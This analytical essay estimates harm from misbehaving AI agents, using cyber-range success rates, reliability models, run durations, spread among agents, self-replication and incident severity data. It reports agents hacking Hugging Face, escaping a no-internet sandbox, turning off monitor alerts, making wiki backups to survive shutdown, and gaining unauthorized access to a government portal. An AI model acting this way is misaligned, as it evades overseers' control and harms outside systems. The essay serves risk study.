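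Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for three successes and from 26% to 88% for six, so the results on The Last Ones alone can't establish that the newer checkpoint was better.

Other models in use at the time were much weaker. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the ranges, so the weak group in a calculation like the one above may not stay weak for long. However, AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

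In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Averaging the three models' success rates would give 67%, a poor estimate for any one of them.

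These results measure the chance of success when a tester has told the model to attack, given it network access and, for Zero Energy, disabled its safeguards. A misbehaving instance in ordinary use would have less help. It would also need a lot of time and tokens, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A run capped at one million tokens couldn't support such an attack, however capable the model. But an agent working inside a company may start with the kind of valid credentials that the models on the range had to steal.

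The ranges are also easier than many real targets. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody responding to alerts. A misconfigured router on Zero Energy also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

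### Reliability over many steps

A simple model treats a long attack as a chain of independent steps, each with the same probability of success, s. If any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing n steps is s^n. For a 32-step attack:

0.99^32 ≈ 72%

0.90^32 ≈ 3%

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the length of task a model can complete half the time. The answer is ln 0.5 / ln s steps, where s is the model's reliability per step. That is between six and seven steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

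Under this model, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts correspond to a reliability of 96.3% per step, and the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10 to 98.4%. Opus 4.6 fits less well, because a constant reliability that matched its average of 16 steps would also give about two complete attacks in ten runs, and it completed none. This could be chance, since the model gives about a 9% probability of no complete attacks in ten runs, or a few hard steps may have stopped most of its runs.

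The simple model's biggest flaw is that it leaves out recovery. An agent whose stolen password doesn't work can look for another. If an agent can notice that a step has failed and try again, with the same chance of success each time, its chance of completing all 32 steps rises steeply:

| Success per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
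| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | practically 100% |

With one retry per step, the 90% agent is as likely to succeed as a 99% agent without retries. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

The Last Ones doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm, which makes it easier for an agent to recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeded on 90% of its attempts at each step and could retry without limit. It would always complete the attack eventually. If each failed attempt also had a one-in-five chance of getting the agent shut out, it would complete the attack only about 49% of the time.

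Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, and models became less accurate as the record contained more wrong answers. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

### Time horizons

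METR avoids the problem of modeling individual steps by testing whole tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it predicts a model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has a similar problem with its own cybersecurity tasks. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

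A time horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly indicate how long an agent can run unattended. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that an agent could carry out a harmful plan that depends on laboratory work or on deceiving people for weeks.

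A success rate of 50% is also much higher than the rates that matter for rare harm. If 1,000 misbehaving instances each attempt something with a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. METR runs each task six times, and six failures rule out only success rates above 39%, with 95% confidence. A model that fails all six runs could still succeed at the task one time in ten.

METR's results also show that success depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about one task in 32. Copies of a model that attempt the same harmful task are therefore likely to succeed or fail together, and more attempts will do little to raise the chance of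 success if the model lacks a necessary skill.

### Whether rare failures are competent

The ranges and time horizons measure what a model can do when it is trying to complete a tester's task. A misbehaving instance might be less capable if whatever made it misbehave also left it confused.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models' errors are systematic or erratic. They split error into two parts:

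error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, but if its answers vary between attempts, it also has variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

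Models' errors became more erratic as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning had more erratic errors than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions and somewhat more erratic ones on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

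*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the questions, not the models. The tasks also had well-defined correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't believe any involved a badly specified training goal. They worry that bias would come to dominate where the training goal was wrong. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its Hugging Face attackers for misbehavior.

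A more basic objection is that error-incoherence is only a proportion. RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could be extremely capable. In the comments, one of the researchers replied that such a model would still be safer than one with the same bias in every copy, because its unintended goals would be less likely to agree across instances or over time.

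The objection is particularly serious for rare misbehavior. Suppose a model carries out a flawless attack in one run in a million and otherwise behaves correctly. If an attack scores 1 and correct behavior scores 0, then at an attack rate of p, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p − p². Variance therefore accounts for 1 − p of the error, or 99.9999%. By this measure, any rare failure that could happen on any run will look almost perfectly incoherent, however competently the model carries it out. If the same overall rate came from one query in a million that always triggered the attack, the measure would be zero.

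The harm a single instance can do depends on whether its actions fit together within one run. Hägele and colleagues measured consistency across runs, and they acknowledged in their replies that consistency within a run is a separate property they had not studied. A model could choose a different unauthorized goal in each run and pursue each one effectively.

The incidents of 2026 show that misbehaving agents can be effective. The Hugging Face attackers continued their unauthorized effort for days, and outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. The Decoder describes another case, from AISI's cheating study, in which a configuration error had made a model's task unsolvable. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure. AISI said the attempt might have worked against less secure systems.

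Some of these agents were also badly mistaken about their situation. The Hugging Face attackers were wrong about the scorer, and Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated, but their individual steps still worked. An agent's confusion about its goal or setting therefore provides only limited protection against harm.

However, we can't use these incidents to estimate what share of misbehaving instances are capable of serious harm. Most came from hacking exercises, where the model had hacking tools and instructions to use them, and clumsy attempts are less likely to harm anyone or make the news. Estimating the share would require counting all attempts, including failures. The companies could give outsiders their first direct estimate by publishing the share of attempts that succeeded among the incidents they are now investigating, broken down by model and level of access.

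## How long a misbehaving run lasts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days, but most language model failures end with the response that contains them. When a chat model invents a footnote, it finishes the reply and does nothing more until the user writes again. The harm can outlast the misbehavior, because the user may believe the footnote for years.

In an agent run, the software around the model calls it again after every step, so the run continues until the agent declares the task finished, the budget runs out or someone stops it. Persistent agents like those in the Hugging Face incident rarely declare the task finished unless they succeed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort.

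Misbehavior can also continue after the run ends. Many agents can save notes for later sessions, and the agent encounters any bad instruction in them each time it reads them. A scheduled job, a program that a computer starts at set times, keeps running without further calls to a model. Agents can also find what other agents have saved. According to OpenAI, the unauthorized communication among its agents often began when one agent stored a note for its own use and others came across it.

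Such leftovers can be hard to clear, as happened on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in 2026. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers found posts about preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in June, one agent created a backup page meant to outlast the deletions, and stopping that agent would not have removed the page.

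Persistence, or how long a misbehavior continues, depends on how long a single run lasts and how many later runs carry the misbehavior on.

### A constant chance of being stopped

The simplest model of a single run gives it the same chance of ending in every minute, however long it has already lasted. If the mean duration is m, the share of runs still going after time T is:

share still going = e^(−T/m)

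This is the earlier formula for the chance that many calls all pass without a misbehavior, with very short time intervals in place of calls.

The one-in-a-million example gave 912,500 occurrences a year. In reality most of those would be single chat replies, but the table shows the case where all of them happen in agent runs.

| Mean duration | Share lasting over a day | Runs a year lasting over a day | Runs a year lasting over a week |
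|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 26 billion | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 2 hours | 1 in 163,000 | 5.6 | practically 0 |
| 4 hours | 1 in 403 | 2,260 | practically 0 |
| 12 hours | 1 in 7.4 | 123,000 | 0.8 |
| 24 hours | 1 in 2.7 | 336,000 | 830 |

Suppose 2,500 new cases of misbehavior start each day. If they last one hour on average, a run would last a day or more about once in 29,000 years. If they last twelve hours on average, 123,000 runs a year would last that long, which is 3.6 billion times as many. The total time that agents spend misbehaving would grow only twelvefold, with the number of runs under way at any moment rising from about 104 to 1,250.

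The right comparison depends on the type of harm. If an agent does a little damage every hour, total time matters most, and a twelvefold increase in the mean duration causes twelve times the damage. A long attack does no harm until it is nearly complete, so the number of long runs matters more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. If misbehaving runs lasted one hour on average, about one every five years would last that long, compared with about 253,000 a year if they averaged twelve hours.

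### Runs that escape early notice

If the chance that a misbehaving run ends stays constant over time, a run that has already lasted ten hours has the same average time remaining as one that has just started. This is unrealistic if some runs are harder to notice or stop than others. The easier ones end first, so the harder ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

Suppose that 99.9% of misbehaving runs last one hour on average and the other 0.1% last 100 hours on average. The overall mean is only 1.1 hours, but about 718 runs a year would last over a day, compared with 0.0003 if all runs had the same constant chance of ending and the same overall mean. After seven hours, half of the runs still going belong to the 100-hour group, and after a day practically all of them do. A run that has already lasted a day will therefore continue for another 100 hours on average.

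The average stopping time is therefore a poor target for a developer. If better monitoring cut the mean for the ordinary runs from one hour to ten minutes, the overall average would fall from 66 minutes to 16, but 718 runs would still last over a day, because almost all of those come from the other group.

A misbehaving run can also move itself into the difficult group. OpenAI disclosed that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a system that monitors the company's models (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

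Some safeguards instead make long runs more likely to end. With a twelve-hour budget, for example, the software ends every run within twelve hours, although the run's notes and scheduled jobs can last longer. A monitor that reads the whole run also has more evidence as the run gets longer. OpenAI describes such a monitor for its long-running models, and it can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, the set of replays was small and included only misbehavior that OpenAI had already found.

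### The run of September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training contacted a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), it first asked the chatbot for the capital of France, apparently as a test, and then sent 18 more questions. OpenAI rated the incident much less serious than the earlier ones.

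OpenAI published the times for this incident. The first outside reply arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. An automatic stop should have ended the run, but it failed, and Infobae reports that this caused confusion about whether anyone needed to step in. Staff finally ended the run by hand at 12:34. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same sequence in rounder numbers, with an alert within 15 minutes, a human acknowledgment three minutes later and a manual stop two and a half hours after that.

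The run continued for 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first reply, and 91% of that time came after a person had seen the alert. Faster detection would have saved at most 12 minutes.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026). On September 20, the alert came well within 30 minutes, but the pause came about two hours late. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced those measures on August 18. The company has since revised its procedures for intervening.

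Automatic stops also interrupt harmless runs when the monitor raises a false alarm. If a company's agents carried out ten million runs a week and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 (both assumed), automatic stops would interrupt 1,000 harmless runs a week. Having a person spend ten minutes checking each of these alerts first would take 167 hours a week, or about four full-time staff. A large company could afford this, but each misbehaving run would continue while its alert waited for review.

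One incident is too little data to estimate the mean duration precisely. If the mean were that incident's 2 hours and 44 minutes and the chance of stopping were constant, about 140 of the 912,500 runs would last over a day. But under the same assumption about stopping, a single observation of that length is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any mean from 44 minutes to four and a half days. Practically no runs would last over a day at the low end of that range, and about 730,000 would at the high end.

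The run was probably also easier to stop than many others, since the monitor rated it correctly at once. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. Reviewers had also mistaken some successful contacts for failed attempts. Mediafax does not report how long those runs lasted, but a run presumably lasts longer when its alert looks unimportant.

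### From action to discovery and disclosure

Delays are longest when nobody notices the run while it is happening. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to the Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, during a review of its models' activity, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that, on September 10, according to Mediafax.

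The 84 days measure how long the agency had no reason to look for anything the agent might have left behind, not how long the run lasted. The agent may have finished its work in minutes. Anyone else who found the same weakness during those 84 days could have used it. A similar delay had worse results in the case of the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on July 19, 68 days after the first entry on the board.

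Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, at the end of October 2026 the ledger listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure.

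The true median is probably longer. An incident from September 2026 could enter the October ledger only if its disclosure took less than about two months, and incidents that companies never disclose never enter it. The 70 days also cover the run itself, the time to discovery, the investigation and the decision to publish. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the root cause in full, so readers often can't tell whether the cause was still present during those weeks.

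OpenAI employees had known about the agents on the German wiki for weeks, and the company confirmed its role only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). No clear deadline applied. The EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations about agents that had affected their systems, and it expected its review of past activity to take several months. The number of known long-lasting cases may therefore keep rising even if no new ones occur.

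### When one run draws in others

The survival model treats each run separately, but a run that leaves notes or sends messages can bring others into the misbehavior. A branching process, which epidemiologists also use for outbreaks, describes this spread. Let R be the average number of later runs that each affected run draws in. One starting run draws in R others on average, those draw in R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

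expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average chain contains two runs at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9, and 100 at R = 0.99. Above R = 1 the sum has no finite value, and a chain may keep growing until conditions change.

Chains vary greatly in length. If the number of further runs that each run draws in follows a Poisson distribution, 41% of chains at R = 0.9 consist of the first run alone, and a few very long chains account for most of the average of 10. Even when R is above 1, many chains die out by chance while they are still small, about 82% of them at R = 1.1 and about 42% at R = 1.5.

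The formula assumes that R stays the same from one generation to the next. In practice R eventually falls, because the supply of fresh runs is limited and people notice large chains and intervene. The Poisson figures also assume that runs draw in others independently and at the same average rate. A public message board violates this assumption, because a single note can reach hundreds of agents. Suppose that one affected run in 100 posts a note that draws in 90 others, and that the remaining 99 draw in nobody. R is still 0.9 and the average chain still contains 10 runs, but 99% of chains now contain only the starting run, while the other 1% average 901 runs. A developer who examined 50 cases would have a 61% chance of seeing no spread.

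R also depends on how long each run, or whatever it leaves behind, stays active. If an active run draws in b others per hour on average and remains active for m hours, then:

R = b × m

If we assume b = 0.3 and m = 3 hours, R is 0.9 and the average chain has 10 runs, with 30 hours of misbehavior in total. If the developer cut the mean to one hour, R would fall to 0.3 and the total to about 1.4 hours, so a threefold cut in stopping time would reduce misbehavior 21-fold. If the mean rose to four hours, R would be 1.2 and chains could grow without limit. The manual stop on September 20 took nearly three hours. A similar delay would matter far more for an agent that was recruiting others than for one asking a chatbot questions.

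The number of runs that can read a note affects b, so R can rise with the size of a deployment even if the model doesn't change. With 25% more agents sharing the same storage, an R of 0.9 could become 1.125. Growth in use normally raises the expected count in proportion, but here it could also mean that chains no longer reliably die out. The message board in the Hugging Face incident grew from one request for help to about 1,200 participants in five days. Under the Poisson version of the model, that growth would be practically impossible if R had been 0.9 throughout.

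How this model affects the yearly count depends on what the rate of one in a million covers. If it covers only runs that start misbehaving on their own, an R of 0.9 turns 912,500 starts into about 9.1 million affected runs. If a tester measured it over all traffic, it already includes the runs that others drew in. The 912,500 occurrences would then be about 91,000 chains averaging 10 runs each, and multiplying by 10 would count the drawn-in runs twice.

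### Copies

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would not need to draw in other agents. Copies would also make a misbehavior harder to end, because someone would have to stop every one. With a mean duration of twelve hours, a single run has a 14% chance of lasting over a day. If ten copies had the same mean duration and ended independently, there would be a 77% chance that at least one lasted over a day.

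AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses simplified tasks to track the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power or passing identity checks. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on these component tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. AISI argues that a model that can't do all of the tasks probably can't replicate itself, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed at replicating itself.

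A 60% average is weak evidence of how often a model would complete the whole process. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed 13% of the time. But a model that always succeeded at two steps, managed the third 40% of the time and always failed the fourth would also average 60%, yet never replicate. The second pattern may be closer to what AISI found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

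The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier. AISI's later results on simulated networks show large gains in breaking into machines and moving between them, which would help with some of the steps. The results don't show whether a model could pay for computing power over months or keep a copy running while someone tried to remove it.

How long a run lasts also depends on what the agent copies. An agent could install its software on a hundred rented servers and still need the developer's computers for every call to the model. The developer could then stop all hundred copies by refusing those calls. If the agent had also copied the model's weights, the copies could run without the developer, and anyone trying to stop them would have to find each server.

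## How harm is distributed across incidents

An agent can misbehave for days and do no damage, or delete a company's only backup in a minute. Turning a number of incidents into an amount of harm therefore requires their severity, the amount of harm that one incident does:

expected total harm = expected count × mean severity

Ordinary incidents are enough to estimate the number of misbehaviors, but their mean severity may depend on incidents that have never happened. Suppose that each of the 912,500 misbehaviors a year in the main example does $1,000 of damage, except that one in 10 million does $100 billion. These rare incidents raise the mean from $1,000 to $11,000 and account for 91% of the expected harm. But there is only a 9% chance of seeing one in a given year, and a 40% chance of seeing none in ten years. A company that had seen none in ten years would calculate a mean of $1,000 from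 its records, which is too low by a factor of 11. If one then happened, the mean for that year would be about $111,000.

### Thin and heavy tails

How much the largest incidents matter depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, they become rarer very fast. In a heavy-tailed one, they do so more slowly. The standard heavy-tailed example is the power law:

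P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−α)

Here X is the severity of a randomly chosen incident, x₀ is the smallest possible severity, and α is the tail exponent. The chance of an incident more than 10,000 times the minimum size is 10,000^(−α). That is 1 in 10,000 at α = 1 and 1 in 100 million at α = 2. With 912,500 incidents a year, there would be about 91 such incidents a year at α = 1 and one every 110 years at α = 2.

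The table compares three assumed distributions in which the median incident costs $1,000.

| | Exponential | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Mean | $1,443 | $1,414 | infinite |
| Chance of more than $10,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of more than $1 million | practically 0 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Incidents a year above $1 million | practically 0 | 0.46 | 456 |
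| Incidents a year above $1 billion | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.46 |

The exponential and the power law with α = 2 have the same median and nearly the same mean, so no one could tell them apart from those two averages alone. Yet only the power law produces million-dollar incidents, about one every two years.

### Infinite means and real limits

For α above 1, the mean of a power law is αx₀/(α − 1). At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite. When α is exactly 1, incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, so every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the mean, about 2.3x₀. Incident size has no maximum in the model, so these amounts add up without limit. When α is below 1, each tenfold range adds more than the one before it.

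Some real harms come mostly from the largest incidents. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reports a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach. With that exponent, each tenfold range of breach size contributes about twice as much to the total number of identities lost as the range below it.

A breach can't expose more records than exist. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same point about pandemics, which can't kill more people than are alive, so the infinite mean is only apparent. A limit makes the mean finite, but its value depends heavily on the limit. If α is 0.7, the mean is about 50 times the minimum when no incident can exceed 10,000 times the minimum, and about 835 times the minimum when the limit is 100 million times the minimum. Thousands of small incidents would provide almost no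 information about which limit is right.

In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) proposed a way to estimate the mean of data that have an upper limit but appear to have an infinite mean. They transform the data to remove the limit, fit the tail with extreme value theory, and transform the result back. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that, for deaths in wars, this method gives a mean three to four times the average of the recorded wars. Even a long record of wars seems to understate the average, because it contains too few of the largest ones.

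There is no comparable estimate for harm from AI. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closest, with data on the severity of errors by 21 open-weight models. For 17 of them, severe errors were more common than an exponential distribution predicts, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any. The severity scale had only eight steps above zero, so the results provide little evidence about errors beyond the top of the scale. Error severity is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a badly wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it.

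The distribution can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident are rising. Its examples run from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits in 2026. If so, expected harm could grow even if the incident rate fell every year.

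Severity data are usually too sparse to check such a claim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted self-driving vehicle incidents by severity and found a slight upward trend, although the frequency of incidents had leveled off. But 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "Substantial", so the trend could easily be due to chance.

### What users report

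The largest public breakdown of minor AI failures by severity comes from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an online collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents.

| Severity | Definition | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
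| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing or unreadable | 27 | 0.7% |

The project is named after reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in ways its designers didn't intend. A report can have several labels, but only 6.0% of reports are labeled as reward hacking. The most common specific label is overeagerness (43.4%), followed by destructive actions (17.2%).

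The project gathers posts from GitHub (where programmers report software faults), the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and X. A language model labels each post. The published figures exclude posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, and include only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. The project describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events." A high-confidence label can still be wrong, and the model sees only the user's account, so an exaggerated story can get an exaggerated rating.

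A similar study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), did check its labels against human judgment. The researchers searched X for posts with screenshots or shared chats that suggested scheming, and had two experts and nine language models score the same 52 posts. The best model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly more closely (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the experts agreed with each other (0.70). That is encouraging for machine labeling in general, but it shows only that the model read the posts much as the experts did, not that the posts were true.

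Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 separate incidents in five months, none of them catastrophic. Their scores measure how convincing and noteworthy the evidence of scheming is, so we can't use them as a scale of harm. The highest score, 8 out of 9, went to an agent that wrote a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

Neither collection is a random sample of AI failures. People don't bother to post about most small failures, and a company that loses its customers' data has good reasons to stay quiet. GitHub and Hacker News also attract mostly programmers, so failures in hospitals or banks may never show up there. News-based databases have a different bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that journalists favor novel and emotive stories and harms such as deaths.

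Selection of this kind can greatly change the shares. Suppose users reported one in 10,000 negligible incidents, one in 1,000 minor ones, one in 100 significant ones and one in 10 severe ones. The 3,580 rated reports would represent about 16 million incidents, of which about one in 13,000 would be severe, compared with 3.4% of the reports. These reporting rates are invented, and if companies hide their worst losses, the reports could instead understate the severe share.

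The four severity levels are ranked but have no numerical sizes, so any chance of catastrophe estimated by fitting a power law to them depends on the sizes we assume. If the 3.4% of incidents classed as severe are each at least ten times as bad as the smallest incident, the power law's exponent α is about 1.5 and its mean is finite. If they are at least 100 times as bad, α is about 0.7 and the mean is infinite. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) likewise treats the severity scores in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, another public dataset, as a ranking.

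The "severe" harms in this collection are also far from catastrophic. The label fits an agent permanently deleting a student's only copy of a thesis, because that harm is irreversible. The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes its worst cases as "catastrophes worth thousands of dollars". A loss of $10 billion would be a million times as large as one of $10,000. The essay argues that losses are small because people now give AI small jobs, and that they will grow as agents take on more important ones. This prediction about access and capability is plausible, but the 121 severe reports are not evidence for it.

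### One large event or many small ones

Harm can become catastrophic through a single enormous event or through many smaller ones combined. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this distinction to existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

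Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI-generated propaganda, mass surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have undermined trust and made economies unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distrusted and divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario still ends with a large event, but a smaller one than it would take to bring down a society that hadn't already been weakened.

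One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but the world largely recovered, so it is weaker evidence that such damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor them more closely, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

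A high count of minor failures only partly supports the accumulative view, which requires many small harms, because total damage also depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose that 2,500 incidents a day each do one unit of damage to some shared system, and that people repair 10% of the outstanding damage each day. The damage levels off at 25,000 units, because at that point repairs remove 2,500 units a day. If the system fails at 100,000 units, it never fails. If people repair only 2% a day, the same number of incidents pushes the damage toward 125,000 units, and it passes 100,000 after about 80 days.

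By this standard, the user reports are weak evidence of accumulating harm, because almost 79% of them describe a recoverable loss or none. For harm to accumulate, the damage also has to fall on the same system. Deleting a folder on each of ten thousand laptops would hurt many people, but it wouldn't weaken the power grid.

Unsafe code is a better candidate. In the earlier example, ChatGPT put an unsafe line into users' programs 110 times a day, or about 40,000 times a year. Each line might cause no harm for years, and it would stay in the program until someone noticed it. If many of the lines had the same weakness, one attacker could eventually exploit them all at once.

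However, most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario don't come from misbehavior as defined here. Governments choose to run the surveillance, and companies choose to replace their workers. Counting unauthorized actions by AI systems would miss most of that damage, so a low count wouldn't rule out an accumulative catastrophe.

A count of minor failures is even less direct evidence about decisive risks, such as an AI takeover. Minor failures like invented footnotes don't add up to a takeover, however many there are, so the count matters only if it helps estimate the chance of a large failure.

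### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Safety engineers have argued about this inference for decades. In 1931, after analyzing about 50,000 workplace incidents, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Applied to the 912,500 yearly misbehaviors, his ratio would give about 2,800 major accidents a year. There is no reason to expect a ratio from 1930s workplaces to hold for language models, and critics doubt that it held even for workplaces. Nobody can check the ratio because his original data are no longer available.

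Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Accident statistics in most countries support the descriptive claim that serious injuries are rarer than minor ones. That doesn't imply the predictive claim that reducing minor injuries will reduce serious ones in proportion. According to The Safety Mag, Krause told a conference that minor injuries had fallen steadily over ten years while the number of serious injuries and deaths had not changed.

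A likely reason is that the accidents have different causes. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, who noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He found it harder to get managers to look at those hazards because they believed in Heinrich's triangle.

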